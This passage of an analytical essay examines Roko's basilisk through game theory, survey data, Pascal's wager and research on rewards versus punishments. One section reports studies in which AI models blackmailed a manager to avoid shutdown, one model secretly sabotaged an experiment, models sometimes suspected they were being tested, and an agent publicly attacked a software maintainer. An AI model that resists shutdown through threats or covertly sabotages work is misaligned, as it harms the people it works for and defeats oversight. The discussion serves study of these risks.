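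Reactions to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" also provide some evidence about what other people would want. The story describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and *Roko's basilisk* points out that most readers don't come away thinking of Omelas as their ideal society. A defender of Roko could reply that people might become utilitarians if they thought about it more. That is possible, but humanity would have to converge on a view that most people now find repugnant.

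### Whether the threat moves anyone

All of these calculations take for granted that the threat brings in some help. There is very little evidence that it does.

The best data on how much people worry about the basilisk come from a survey of LessWrong readers and former readers. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, it ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents. About one in five of those who answered reported some anxiety about the basilisk (8.8%, plus the 11.8% who worry about everything), but the question counted even a moment's anxiety. On another question, 804 people said they had spent time worrying about the basilisk, and 711 of them said their longest spell lasted an hour or less. Only 29 people said they were worrying about it at the time of the survey, not counting 60 others who worry about everything.

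The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not be accurate even for LessWrong readers, and most other people have never heard of the basilisk. In answer to a separate question, only 75 people (5.1%) said without qualification that Roko's argument was correct, and eight of them had said they didn't know what the argument was.

Anxiety about the basilisk raises the AI's chance of existing only if it leads people to give money or do work that they would not otherwise have done. The survey found that people who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called. This is the closest thing to evidence that the threat works, but it is weak. People who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to donate and to worry about strange things an AI might do, so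 the difference could easily have existed even if Roko had never posted. The most common donation among the worriers was $10, far less than their entire disposable income. People who thought the argument was correct gave about 5% of the total, roughly in line with their share of the answers.

Roko took the threat more seriously than almost anyone, but he looked for a way to escape it without giving up much. When a commenter asked whether he was really carrying out his lottery-ticket plan, he answered "sure". If the most worried people respond this way, an AI that punished everyone who gave less than it wanted would have to punish a great many people and would gain very little extra help.

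## Who would build an AI that punishes, and why not a different one

An AI can't punish anyone unless somebody builds it, and the builders could choose a different design. Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment that *Roko's basilisk* quotes. He saw about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped it, and said that if he had expected this from a particular design, "I would just build a different AI instead".

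Roko had reached much the same conclusion. Another commenter told him that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the Singularity Institute's gates rather than more money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" (quoted in Bensinger, 2015, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*).

Yudkowsky's remark is convincing about builders who can see that their AI will punish people, don't want it to, and are free to change it. Roko was worried about builders who can't see that it will punish people. Other builders might want the punishment, or might help build the AI because they fear what it will do to them if somebody else finishes it.

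### The builders' game

People could in principle build an AI that none of them wants because each fears that the others will build it. Suppose many people could help build it, no single person's help determines whether it gets built, and the AI will punish everyone who refused. As in the earlier example, a person loses 10 by helping and 100 by being punished.

| Your choice | Too few others help, so nobody builds it | Enough others help, so it exists |
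|---|---|---|
| Help | −10 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | −100 |

Your best choice is to do what you expect the others to do. If everyone refuses, everyone gets 0, and if everyone helps, everyone gets −10. Both are equilibria, because nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. Since nobody is tempted to leave the good equilibrium, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, though people sometimes call it one.

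If $p$ is the chance that enough others will help, you lose $100p$ on average by refusing, so helping is better for you when $p$ is above 10%. In general, the threshold is again $c/H$, what you lose by helping divided by the harm of the punishment.

A harsher punishment lowers the threshold, so it takes less suspicion of other people to make you help.

Everyone would move from the good equilibrium to the bad one only if people came to believe that many others were about to give in. A few frightened people wouldn't cause this unless others expected the fear to spread. Moving back is harder, because anyone who refuses alone loses 100. People would need to see that others were refusing too, for example because governments had banned such designs or the leading developers had publicly rejected them.

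Dictatorships can survive on this kind of mutual fear, but they have police who punish people now. Even if everyone were helping to build the AI, they could all stop on any day before they finished without being punished, because the AI wouldn't exist yet.

The bad equilibrium is also vulnerable at the end of the project, because the last person who can change the AI's design before it starts running could remove its disposition to punish. Then nobody would be punished, including her, and the world would still get the AI's other benefits. If people expect her to do this, they have no reason to help out of fear. This argument fails only if she wants people to suffer, doesn't realise that the AI will punish them, or thinks that somebody else will put the disposition back.

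A commenter on Bensinger's post suggested that builders should demand more from the AI. Unless it went far out of its way to please him, he would spite it by building a different AI that turned everything into paperclips. This is a terrible plan, but he was right that the builders have the leverage, because the AI can't exist without them and they choose what to build before it can act.

### Remote causes

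Charles Stross objects that people today would be only remote causes of an AI that developed by improving itself. This makes it less clear who the builders are, because if each version designs the next, people choose only the first design. If each of 20 generations has a 90% chance of passing on the disposition to punish, the chance that it survives to the end is about 12%. At 99% per generation, the chance is 82%, and an AI that cared about its goals would try to make sure its successors shared them. The same arithmetic applies to a disposition not to punish, so choosing a good design at the start doesn't guarantee that later versions will keep it.

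Stross's comparison with Hitler's great-great-grandmother is a good objection to holding people responsible, but Roko's AI punishes people to influence them, not because they deserve it. A remote cause can still be a necessary one, since Hitler would never have existed if that woman had not had children.

She couldn't have known this, though, so no threat could have influenced her. The same is true of most people whose work contributes a little to a future AI. If the AI were to threaten its makers, the versions just before it would be much better targets, because they would have more influence over its design and could predict it far more accurately than any human donor.

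### Building it on purpose or out of fear

A group that wanted power could build an AI to punish people who hadn't helped the group. This avoids the main problem with Roko's argument, because the builders exist before their targets decide whether to help. They can announce the threat, publish the AI's design, and show that the AI will follow through. The targets don't have to predict a superintelligence from first principles or accept an unusual decision theory to see why they should worry.

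But this is extortion, and people can respond by calling the police, taking away the group's computers, or helping its competitors. The group would also have to convince people that it was likely to succeed. If it had a 1% chance of building the first superhuman AI, the punishment would have to be more than 100 times as bad as helping before a self-interested person would help. Announcing the plan would probably also lower the group's chances, for the reason that Roko's commenter gave. Bensinger notes that although websites describe the basilisk as an argument for getting people to donate, they never cite anyone who has used it that way.

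People might also build the AI out of fear. In the best-known example, which is fictional, a programmer called Gilfoyle in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* decides to work on an AI project and gives Roko's basilisk as his reason. A recent defence of the basilisk argument ends with a similar but serious recommendation that people who have thought about the basilisk in enough depth should speed up AI progress.

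Even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument, whether that is good advice depends on how much they care about other people. Suppose a frightened engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of a punishing AI, and that the punishment would do her 1,000 units of harm. Her expected loss is 50. If helping would remove the whole risk to herself but set her back 10 units, her expected gain is 40. If she works on a safer design instead, she might lower the chance of a punishing AI by only one in a million, which is worth 0.001 units to her.

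Now suppose that a million other people face the same punishment, and that she cares about each of them as much as herself. Lowering the chance that the punishing AI is built by one in a million is then worth 1,000. Helping the AI would raise that chance by a similar amount, which does far more harm than the 40 she saves. So a selfish person who fears punishment has a reason to help the AI, but an altruist, as Roko's donors were, has a much stronger reason to work against it.

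Even the engineer's selfish calculation assumes that the AI will spare her. Another commenter on Bensinger's post observed that someone who threatens you has shown that they don't care about your interests, so you can't rely on their promises. Speeding up AI progress in general also doesn't make the resulting AI more likely to punish people who held back. If the engineer helps produce an AI that punishes nobody, she is just as safe, and so is everyone who didn't help.

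Also, very few people seem frightened enough to matter, judging by the 2016 survey. Companies build AI to make a profit and to keep competitors from building it first. Those pressures may well lead to a dangerous AI, but they don't favour one that tortures its former critics.

### Building it by accident

Roko worried that people might build a punishing AI by accident, and there is now some evidence about that risk. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested what AI models would do when threatened with replacement. The Decoder reported that the models worked as email agents at a fictional company, where they had access to sensitive information and nobody checked what they sent. In one scenario, a manager who was having an affair was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 wrote to him, threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Nobody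 had told it to behave maliciously, although the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. VentureBeat reported rates of 65% to 96% for leading models when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goals and the company's. The models' output often acknowledged that the blackmail was wrong. Grok 3 Beta's output, for example, described its plan as risky and unethical, but possibly the most effective way to get a delay.

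Anthropic has since found ways to reduce this behaviour. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blogger who summarised the results, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the same test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original problem largely to gaps in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and rarely asked the model to act on its own. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, probably based on science fiction it had learned from. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

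The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, including one for blackmail. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

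A score of 0% doesn't show that a model is safe in general, because a model can learn to pass one test without becoming safer in other situations. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to those in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than some later models. Later models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test.

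In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models from several companies and found new kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on an AI model and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only one did so, and only once, though many interfered openly. The researchers looked for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens in normal use.

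All this makes it more plausible that a future AI will do something terrible that its builders didn't intend, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI will be like Roko's. A model that blackmails a manager is trying to prevent a shutdown he can still cancel, so even a CDT agent could have a reason to send the threat. Roko's AI punishes people when there is nothing left to prevent. The 2025 tests examined whether models would make threats, not whether they would carry out threats that had failed. To test that, researchers could tell the model that its replacement was now certain and see whether it revealed the affair anyway.

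A real incident comes closer. An autonomous AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When one of its maintainers rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. It had retaliated against a particular person for a decision he had already made, apparently without any exotic decision theory. But Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to make him reverse the decision. He could still have done that, whereas nobody can go back and help create an AI that already exists.

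If models do learn how to behave from science fiction, the basilisk could also arise by accident in another way. Their training data presumably includes many accounts of Roko's basilisk, and a powerful model in a strange situation might imitate the basilisk. It would punish people because the character does, not because the threat had helped to create it. Helping such an AI might not protect anyone much, since it might not follow the rules in Roko's post very closely. This is speculative, but it is one of the few routes that don't depend on the AI having an incentive to punish. The results with stories about well-behaved AIs suggest that developers could make this outcome less likely.

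### What developers tell their models

Some companies now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, so we have better evidence of what builders want than we did in 2010. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training. According to the passages Lynch and colleagues quote, Claude should not deceive or manipulate the people it answers to or secretly sabotage their work, and it should behave the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching.

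A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to adopt goals of their own, including self-preservation and enforcing laws or morality. The ban on self-preservation as a goal would rule out the AI's motive in many retellings, where it punishes people because it wanted to exist. The ban on enforcing laws or morality is more relevant to Roko's version, where the AI punishes people for giving too little to a good cause.

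An AI that followed either of these documents would not torture people for failing to help create it. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that builders would choose a different kind of AI, at least for the companies concerned. It does little to answer Roko's worry about accidents, because a model may not turn out as its developers intended. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its values. The documents also don't affect developers who don't use them. According to Lynch and colleagues, Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models.

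### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

Even if some future AI does punish people for what they did before it existed, it might punish those who helped create it. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to postulate an AI with the opposite aims as to postulate Roko's.

This resembles the many gods objection to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is in everyone's interest, since believers give up little and the reward or punishment could be eternal. Roth (2022), in *Roko's Wager*, describes what they give up as a few Sunday mornings in church, and thinks the argument goes wrong in the assumptions people make before they calculate anything. One of those assumptions is that there is only one possible god. Another god might punish people for worshipping the first, or for believing only because it seemed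 a good bet. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko himself compared the basilisk to the wager in 2020 and said the many gods objection defeats both.

The anthropologist Singler (2018), in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, argues that the basilisk draws on older religious arguments, even though it came from a community that contrasted its rationality with religion. *Roko's basilisk* notes that in some Christian and Islamic theology, people who never heard of the true faith may be saved, while those who heard of it and rejected it go to hell. Roko's AI similarly spares people who never thought about the problem.

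Roko's basilisk resembles older religious arguments, which doesn't make it unsound. But the resemblance may help explain why people find an AI that punishes unhelpful humans so much easier to imagine than the alternatives. Being easy to imagine is poor evidence that such an AI is likely.

Let $p_A$ be the chance of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and $p_B$ the chance of one that punishes people who did. If both punishments do harm $H$ and helping costs $c$, a self-interested person should help only if

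$$(p_A - p_B)\,H > c$$

If the two chances are equal, the left side is zero, however terrible the punishment is. If they are close, the threat is much weaker than it would be without a rival. For example, if $p_A$ is 1 in 500, as Roko guessed, and $p_B$ is 1 in 600, the difference is 1 in 3,000. Helping would then be worthwhile only if the punishment were more than 3,000 times as bad as helping, compared with 500 times if there were no rival.

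Some possible rivals to the basilisk are not very far-fetched. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM hates humanity for creating it and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures indefinitely. The people who built an AI like that would have done better to stop it. A more reasonable AI might penalise people who gave in to threats, because giving in encourages others to make threats.

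A rival AI could weaken the threat without punishing anybody. In his 2010 comment, reproduced on the LessWrong page *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel out the effects of blackmail, so that no other superintelligence would have a motive to try it.

The punishing AI might also have to worry that a more powerful AI was simulating it to find out whether it would torture people, since it couldn't rule this out. Current models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, but this doesn't reliably make them behave. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test, and in seven of those 12 it secretly sabotaged the experiment.

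### Small probabilities and long lists

Pascal's mugging is a version of the wager with finite stakes. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to torture an enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You think they are almost certainly lying, but they can always name a bigger number. If you multiply the harm by its probability, and the probability doesn't shrink as fast as the number grows, you eventually hand over your wallet. Most people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about what the flaw is.

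Roko used this kind of reasoning. When someone objected that even a one-in-a-billion probability was too high for the AI, he answered that $10^{50}$ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives $10^{41}$ lives, which would outweigh any ordinary consideration. But he later estimated the probability at 1 in 500, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely disasters. If the probability were that high, it would be reasonable to take the threat seriously, and calling it a mugging wouldn't refute it. A critic would have to show that the figure is far too high, or that some other possibility offsets the threat.

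*Roko's basilisk* argues that people overestimate the probability of the basilisk scenario, and lists 12 assumptions it depends on. These include that a human mind can usefully model a superintelligence, that the AI can make a close copy of you, that it has no better use for its resources, and that any friendly superintelligence would adopt timeless decision theory. Each added assumption makes the scenario less probable, even though the detail can make it more convincing.

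If each of the 12 claims has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all 12 are true is about 28%. At 80% each it is 7%, and at 50% each it is 1 in 4,096. Roko's 1 in 500 would require an average of about 60%.

The list is useful, but anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing its premises into ever smaller pieces and assigning each a middling probability. Four of the 12 items on the list also concern copies, which the AI doesn't need if the target is still alive. With only the other eight, at 60% each, the probability rises from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 60.

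The idea of an AI that punishes helpers also depends on a long list of assumptions, many of which it shares with the basilisk. The length of the list therefore affects how much people should worry about future AIs punishing them, but it is little evidence about whether helping would make them safer.

### Whether the possibilities cancel out

The best reply to the many gods objection is that the possible AIs aren't equally likely. Whatever an AI wants, it can usually achieve more of it by existing, and by existing sooner. AM, which hates having been created, is a much stranger kind of AI than one that is glad somebody built it. We can know this without understanding a superintelligence in detail. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but we can safely predict that it will normally give up a pawn rather than its queen.

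This seems right about what most AIs would want, but it doesn't follow that they would punish people. An AI that wanted to exist would have a reason to punish people who refused to help only if it followed a suitable decision theory and those people's choices depended on what it would do. These are the problematic assumptions discussed earlier. The chess comparison doesn't support them, because they don't concern whether the AI values its existence.

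An AI that wants to exist also wants its competitors not to exist. Suppose ten AIs are equally likely to be built, but only one will be, and each would punish everyone who didn't help it. If you help one, you will still be punished if any of the other nine is built, so you have removed only a tenth of the risk. If those nine would punish people who helped a competitor even 12% more severely than people who helped nobody, you would be better off helping nobody.

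Defenders of the argument have suggested that the possible AIs might cooperate instead. All of them would come from human research, so they might share a policy of punishing anyone who held that research back. The basilisk is by far the most famous threat of this kind, so they might naturally settle on its policy. But its fame also gives builders a reason to guard against it, and it is hard to see why AIs with different goals would value one another's existence nearly as much as their own.

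Punishing AIs might disagree about what counts as help. Roko's AI wanted people to reduce existential risk. Hurrying the development of AI may increase that risk, so Roko's AI would have reason to punish people who did it. An indifferent AI that only wanted to exist sooner would have reason to punish people who urged caution. These are the two main versions of the basilisk, and someone who campaigned for slower AI development to satisfy the first would give the second a reason to punish them.

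## Rewards and punishments compared as incentives

An AI that wanted help from people who lived before it could promise to reward those who helped instead of threatening those who didn't. People often make this objection by saying that positive reinforcement would be more rational than punishment. They are right to consider rewards, but "reinforcement" is the wrong word for a promised reward.

### Reinforcement and incentives

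A rat that gets food whenever it presses a lever will press it more often, which psychologists call reinforcement. The food comes after the act and changes what the rat does next time, even if the rat didn't expect it. An incentive, by contrast, works only if people foresee it. A driver may slow down because she expects a fine, even if she has never paid one.

Once the AI exists, rewarding people for helping to create it can't reinforce that decision, because nobody will ever make it again. Only an incentive that donors expected beforehand could have influenced what they did.

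The sociologist Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, notes that rewards have generally changed people's behaviour more effectively than punishments in laboratory experiments and in therapy. But people in such research can usually act again after experiencing the consequences, which the donors can't do.

For someone who is only working out whether to join in, Oliver shows that rewards and punishments are interchangeable. Say that helping costs a person $c$, and that she expects a reward $R$ if she helps and a punishment $N$ if she refuses. She helps if

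$$R + N > c$$

The donor in the earlier example loses 10 by giving. A reward of 11 for giving would persuade her, and so would a punishment of 11 for not giving, or a reward of 5 combined with a punishment of 6. These options differ in how much of the AI's resources they would use.

### How many people the AI would have to reward or punish

Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise is a burden to you if it works, because you have to reward the people who did what you wanted, while a threat is a burden if it fails, because you have to punish the people who didn't.

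Suppose that $n$ people know about the AI's scheme, a share $q$ of them comply, and each reward or punishment costs the AI $k$. Rewards then cost it $nqk$ in total and punishments cost it $n(1-q)k$, so rewards are cheaper if $q$ is below one half. The legal scholars Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, credit this rule to Wittman (1984), in *Liability for Harm or Restitution for Benefit?*

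If a million people know about the basilisk, the numbers are as follows:

| People who help | Rewards needed | Punishments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 999,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If only 1,000 people help, each reward could take almost 999 times as many resources as each punishment, and rewarding the helpers would still take fewer resources overall than punishing everyone else. If the threat persuades nearly everyone to help, punishment would take fewer resources overall because there would be few people to punish.

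The survey evidence suggests that the first row is closer to the truth. But defenders of the basilisk argument think that people who understand the threat will give in to it, and if they are right, the AI will have almost nobody to punish. So the objection that rewards require fewer resources than punishments depends on the further claim that most people would refuse.

Roko's own guess, that the AI might punish the less generous half of existing donors, falls exactly on the dividing line. Comparing donors with one another also removes the main advantage of a threat, because if every donor doubles their gift, there is still a less generous half, and the AI has to punish just as many people as before.

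The AI would also care how many extra helpers it got. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 helpers would have helped anyway. Unless the AI can tell which ones they are, it has to reward them too, so it gives ten rewards for each extra helper, compared with the 9,990 punishments it would have to inflict for each one if it used a threat.

So far, a reward and a punishment have cost the AI the same, which is plausible only if it is indifferent to people. As before, let $r$ stand for the resources it uses on each person and $s$ for how bad each punished person's suffering is by its values. Rewards are then cheaper if

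$$q < \frac{r+s}{2r+s}$$

With $s$ at zero, this is one half again. If the suffering matters 98 times as much to the AI as the resources, rewards are a smaller sacrifice for it than punishments unless more than 99% of people comply. Each copy would probably take a tiny share of a powerful AI's computing resources, so the ratio could be far higher than 98. And since a benevolent AI wants people to be happy, it might not see the rewards as a sacrifice at all. The objection is therefore much stronger against Roko's AI than against the indifferent AI in many retellings, and it fails against one that enjoys hurting people.

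Even if all million people helped, an AI that misclassified 1% of them would still use resources punishing 10,000 helpers. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that mistakes weaken rewards and punishments equally. If the AI wrongly classifies a quarter of the helpers and a quarter of the refusers, either incentive has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

### How large the threat should be

Schelling noticed that exaggerating a promise is riskier than exaggerating a threat. If you promise someone more than you needed to and they accept, you have to give them the extra. If you threaten to blow up yourself and the other person when something milder would have worked, you lose nothing by exaggerating as long as they give in. An AI that was sure everyone would obey might as well threaten torture.

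This changes if the threat might fail. Schelling showed that the threatener should then choose the smallest threat that still works, and that sometimes no threat is worth making. In the donor's case, the gift is worth 1,000 to the AI. If she is certain that the AI will punish her for refusing, a punishment of just over 10 is enough to persuade her. If she puts the chance at Roko's 1 in 500, the punishment has to be just over 5,000.

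Now suppose that the AI counts her suffering in the same units as its own gains, and ignore the resources it uses. If a share $P$ of people like her refuse despite the threat, a punishment of size $H$ is worth threatening only when

$$1000(1-P) > PH$$

The small threat is worthwhile as long as no more than about 99% of the people threatened refuse, while the large one is worthwhile only if fewer than about 17% do. Doubt therefore makes a threat less likely to be worthwhile for a benevolent AI, because people who doubt the threat are more likely to refuse, and the AI has to threaten something worse to persuade them.

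Threats have another advantage over rewards. Someone whose threat works can make it again, whereas someone who pays a reward no longer has it to offer. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) gives the example of a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, but the criminal returns the next day with the same threat and the owner pays again, spending $180 in total to save something worth $100.

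In the most extreme example, a dictator with a single bullet rules six billion people. The first person obeys to avoid getting shot, so the dictator still has the bullet when he threatens the second, and so on. If everyone refused together, he could kill only one of them, but nobody wants to be the person he shoots.

The trick relies on people being unable to coordinate and on each person knowing that they are next. A future AI can't threaten people one after another, because they have all made their decisions by the time it exists. If a million people refused and the AI could punish only one, each would face a one-in-a-million risk of punishment. An AI with a planet-sized computer could punish them all, so it wouldn't need to make one punishment deter many people.

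### Attracting people or scaring them off

A reward and a punishment that influence a donor equally still leave her in different positions. If giving costs her 10 and the AI rewards her with 15, she ends up 5 better off than if she had never heard of the AI. If it instead threatens her with a punishment of 15, she loses 10 by giving or 15 by refusing. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that rewards therefore attract people to an activity, while punishments drive them away.

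Roko's AI punishes only people who knew about existential risk, so the easiest way to be safe is never to find out. Someone who has heard a vague rumour has a reason to stop reading, and people who already know have a reason not to tell friends they care about. This is a serious problem because in 2010 the cause needed more supporters. Wittman's rule of thumb is to reward activities that benefit other people and punish activities that harm them. Donations to reduce existential risk clearly benefit other people, so the rule favours rewarding them.

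People who expect a reward want the AI to know what they did. They would keep proof of it, and those who expected to die before being rewarded might leave detailed records of themselves so that the AI could rebuild them. People who expect punishment have the opposite incentive, like the LessWrong users who wanted to erase the evidence of themselves. An AI that relied on copies of the dead would therefore find it much easier to reward them than to punish them.

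In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) recommends threats to stop people from doing something and promises to get them to act. One reason is that a threat meant to make someone act needs a deadline, or they can keep putting it off. The deadline for helping to create an AI is the day somebody finishes it, and nobody knows when that will be.

Rewards are also better when it isn't clear who can comply. For example, the law gives composers copyright instead of punishing everyone who fails to write good music. In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci see a general trend towards rewards in modern legal systems, and they think problems of this kind help to explain it. Most people who have heard of the basilisk couldn't do useful AI research even under threat. This matters less for Roko's version, because his AI wanted money from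 people who were already giving some.

### What the experiments found

Economists have compared rewards and punishments in games with real money, and the results don't support a general claim that rewards work better.

*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002) reports an experiment in which one player proposed how to split $2.40 with another and had to offer at least 40 cents. Depending on the version, the second player could pay to increase the proposer's earnings, pay to reduce them, do either, or do neither. Each cent they spent changed the proposer's earnings by five cents. Proposers made ten decisions, each with a different partner. Rewards alone did little to make proposers more generous, punishments alone did somewhat more, and the combination had a very large effect.

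Many second players spent this money even though they gained nothing by it, since they never met the same proposer twice. Proposers could therefore reasonably expect a stingy offer to annoy someone enough to punish it. A superintelligence may not get annoyed, so donors have much less reason to expect punishment from it.

Punishment also did better than rewards in a 2007 experiment by Sefton, Shupp and Walker, in which players contributed to a common pool and could then reward or punish one another. Labels changed every round, so players couldn't track who had rewarded them. They used rewards less and less as the game went on.

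In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009), Rand, Dreber and colleagues suspected that this sort of anonymity was the problem. They put 192 people into groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds, with fixed identities. In each round, everyone received 20 units and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each unit a player contributed returned only 0.4 units to that player, but if everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units instead of 20.

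Contributions declined in groups where players could neither reward nor punish each other. They stayed high in groups where players could only punish, only reward, or do both, with no significant difference between the three. Groups that could reward earned more than groups that could only punish. When both options were available, groups that tended to reward good contributors contributed more, while punishing poor contributors made no difference to contributions and tended to lower earnings.

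The higher earnings came partly from the rules of the game, in which a reward gave the recipient more than it cost the giver. Groups that could only reward and groups that could only punish earned about the same share of their maximum possible earnings. Rand and colleagues also accept that punishment may work better when strangers interact anonymously and only once.

The broadest evidence comes from *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange that combined 187 results from 76 papers. Rewards increased cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations on average and punishments by 0.70. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person offered a reward cooperated more than about 70% of people with no incentive did, and the average person facing punishment cooperated more than about 76% of them did. The difference between rewards and punishments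 wasn't statistically significant.

Balliet and colleagues also found that punishment worked better in groups that stayed together than in groups that changed or met only once. This is compatible with what Rand and colleagues say about one-time encounters, though the two may seem to conflict. Punishment can be less effective among strangers and still work better there than rewards, which may lose even more of their effect.

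Later work by Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that punishment worked best when it was strong and the punisher had committed to it in advance, though the costs often outweighed the gains. An AI could make its punishment strong, but it could not commit to it in advance because it would not exist yet.

The basilisk is closer to a one-time encounter between strangers than to 50 rounds with the same group, so the experiments that seem most relevant are the ones where rewards did worst. This weakens the claim that psychology or economics has shown an AI would prefer rewards. However, even a one-time game in a laboratory is very different from the basilisk. The players are alive at the same time, the instructions tell them what the other person can do to them, and they collect their earnings at the end of the session. In most of these experiments they also play several rounds and see what happens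 to them after a low contribution, so some of the apparent effect of incentives may be learning from experience. Donors can't learn this way, because they decide before anyone has seen a future AI reward or punish people.

People in these games mostly punish those who contribute little, whereas the AI in Roko's post would punish some of the most generous. The closest parallel is antisocial punishment, in which low contributors punish high contributors. Rand and colleagues say it is common among participants in countries such as Greece and Oman and could easily make groups much worse off.

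### Severe punishments that people doubt

In a simple calculation, a more severe punishment can make up for a lower chance of receiving it. A 10% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million both have an expected loss of 10. The basilisk's power to frighten people depends on this trade-off.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence, and that making long prison sentences even longer deters little additional crime. If donors respond in the same way, a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous punishment will influence them less than an expected-value calculation implies.

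Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2021), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions*, show that certainty also matters more than severity in theory when there are rewards as well as punishments and nobody can opt out. This is probably because a person who gets caught loses the reward too. If she would pay a fine of 100 and lose a bonus of 50, doubling her chance of getting caught doubles her expected loss, but doubling the fine raises it by only two thirds. Roko's donors would be in a similar position, because anyone the AI punished would also miss the life of plenty it gave to others.

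The evidence from crime only partly applies here. Nagin's conclusion is mainly about the risk of getting caught, and an AI with good financial records would catch nearly everyone. Donors doubt whether the AI will exist and whether it will follow through. People who commit crimes may also be unusually willing to take risks or ignore the distant future, while people who donate to prevent human extinction are probably the opposite.

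Cautious people may respond more to an uncertain threat than to an equally uncertain promise. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain that giving in to a threat removes a risk, like buying insurance, while acting on a promise takes one on, like buying a lottery ticket. Each increase in a reward also tends to add less appeal than the last. In the earlier example with Roko's 1 in 500, each punishment had to be as bad as losing 50 lives. An equally doubtful reward would have to be as good as gaining 50 lives, and a donor may find it easier to imagine a torture that bad than a reward that good.

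## Whether a future AI's promise would work better than its threat

In the reward version of the basilisk, a future AI rewards the people who helped create it and leaves everyone else alone. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko's post offered donors only escape from punishment, but others have since suggested that the AI might also reward them.

A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that competition between possible AIs would favor one that offers rewards without threats. An AI that punishes people who refuse and also rewards helpers ("Roko's Judge") would attract more support than one that only punishes. "Roko's Discounter" could undercut the Judge by offering the same terms for a cent instead of everything a person has. "Roko's Benefactor" would drop the punishments, and would win because most people prefer a world with less suffering. Another commenter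 replied that an AI asking for a cent would raise too little money to get built, and that the likely winner is "Roko's Deceiver", which can promise anything because it doesn't have to deliver.

For the Benefactor to win, people must also be fairly unselfish. Suppose a person can help only one AI, thinks the Judge and the Benefactor are equally likely to exist whatever she does, and values either reward at 50 and the Judge's punishment at −100. She expects 25 from helping the Judge and −25 from helping the Benefactor, so if she cares only about herself, she helps the Judge.

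Roko's own solution, in the comments under his 2010 post, was to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people who reduce existential risk). He did not ask for rewards. An AI with this restriction might reward donors or treat them like everyone else.

### Why the AI might not pay

The main problem with the reward version is that the AI has no more reason to keep a promise than to carry out a threat. In the earlier examples, the donor loses 10 by giving the AI a gift worth 1,000 to it. Suppose the AI would promise her a reward worth 50 to her, and would lose 1 by giving it.

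| Outcome | Donor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| She gives and the AI rewards her | 40 | 999 |
| She gives and the AI doesn't reward her | −10 | 1,000 |
| She refuses | 0 | 0 |

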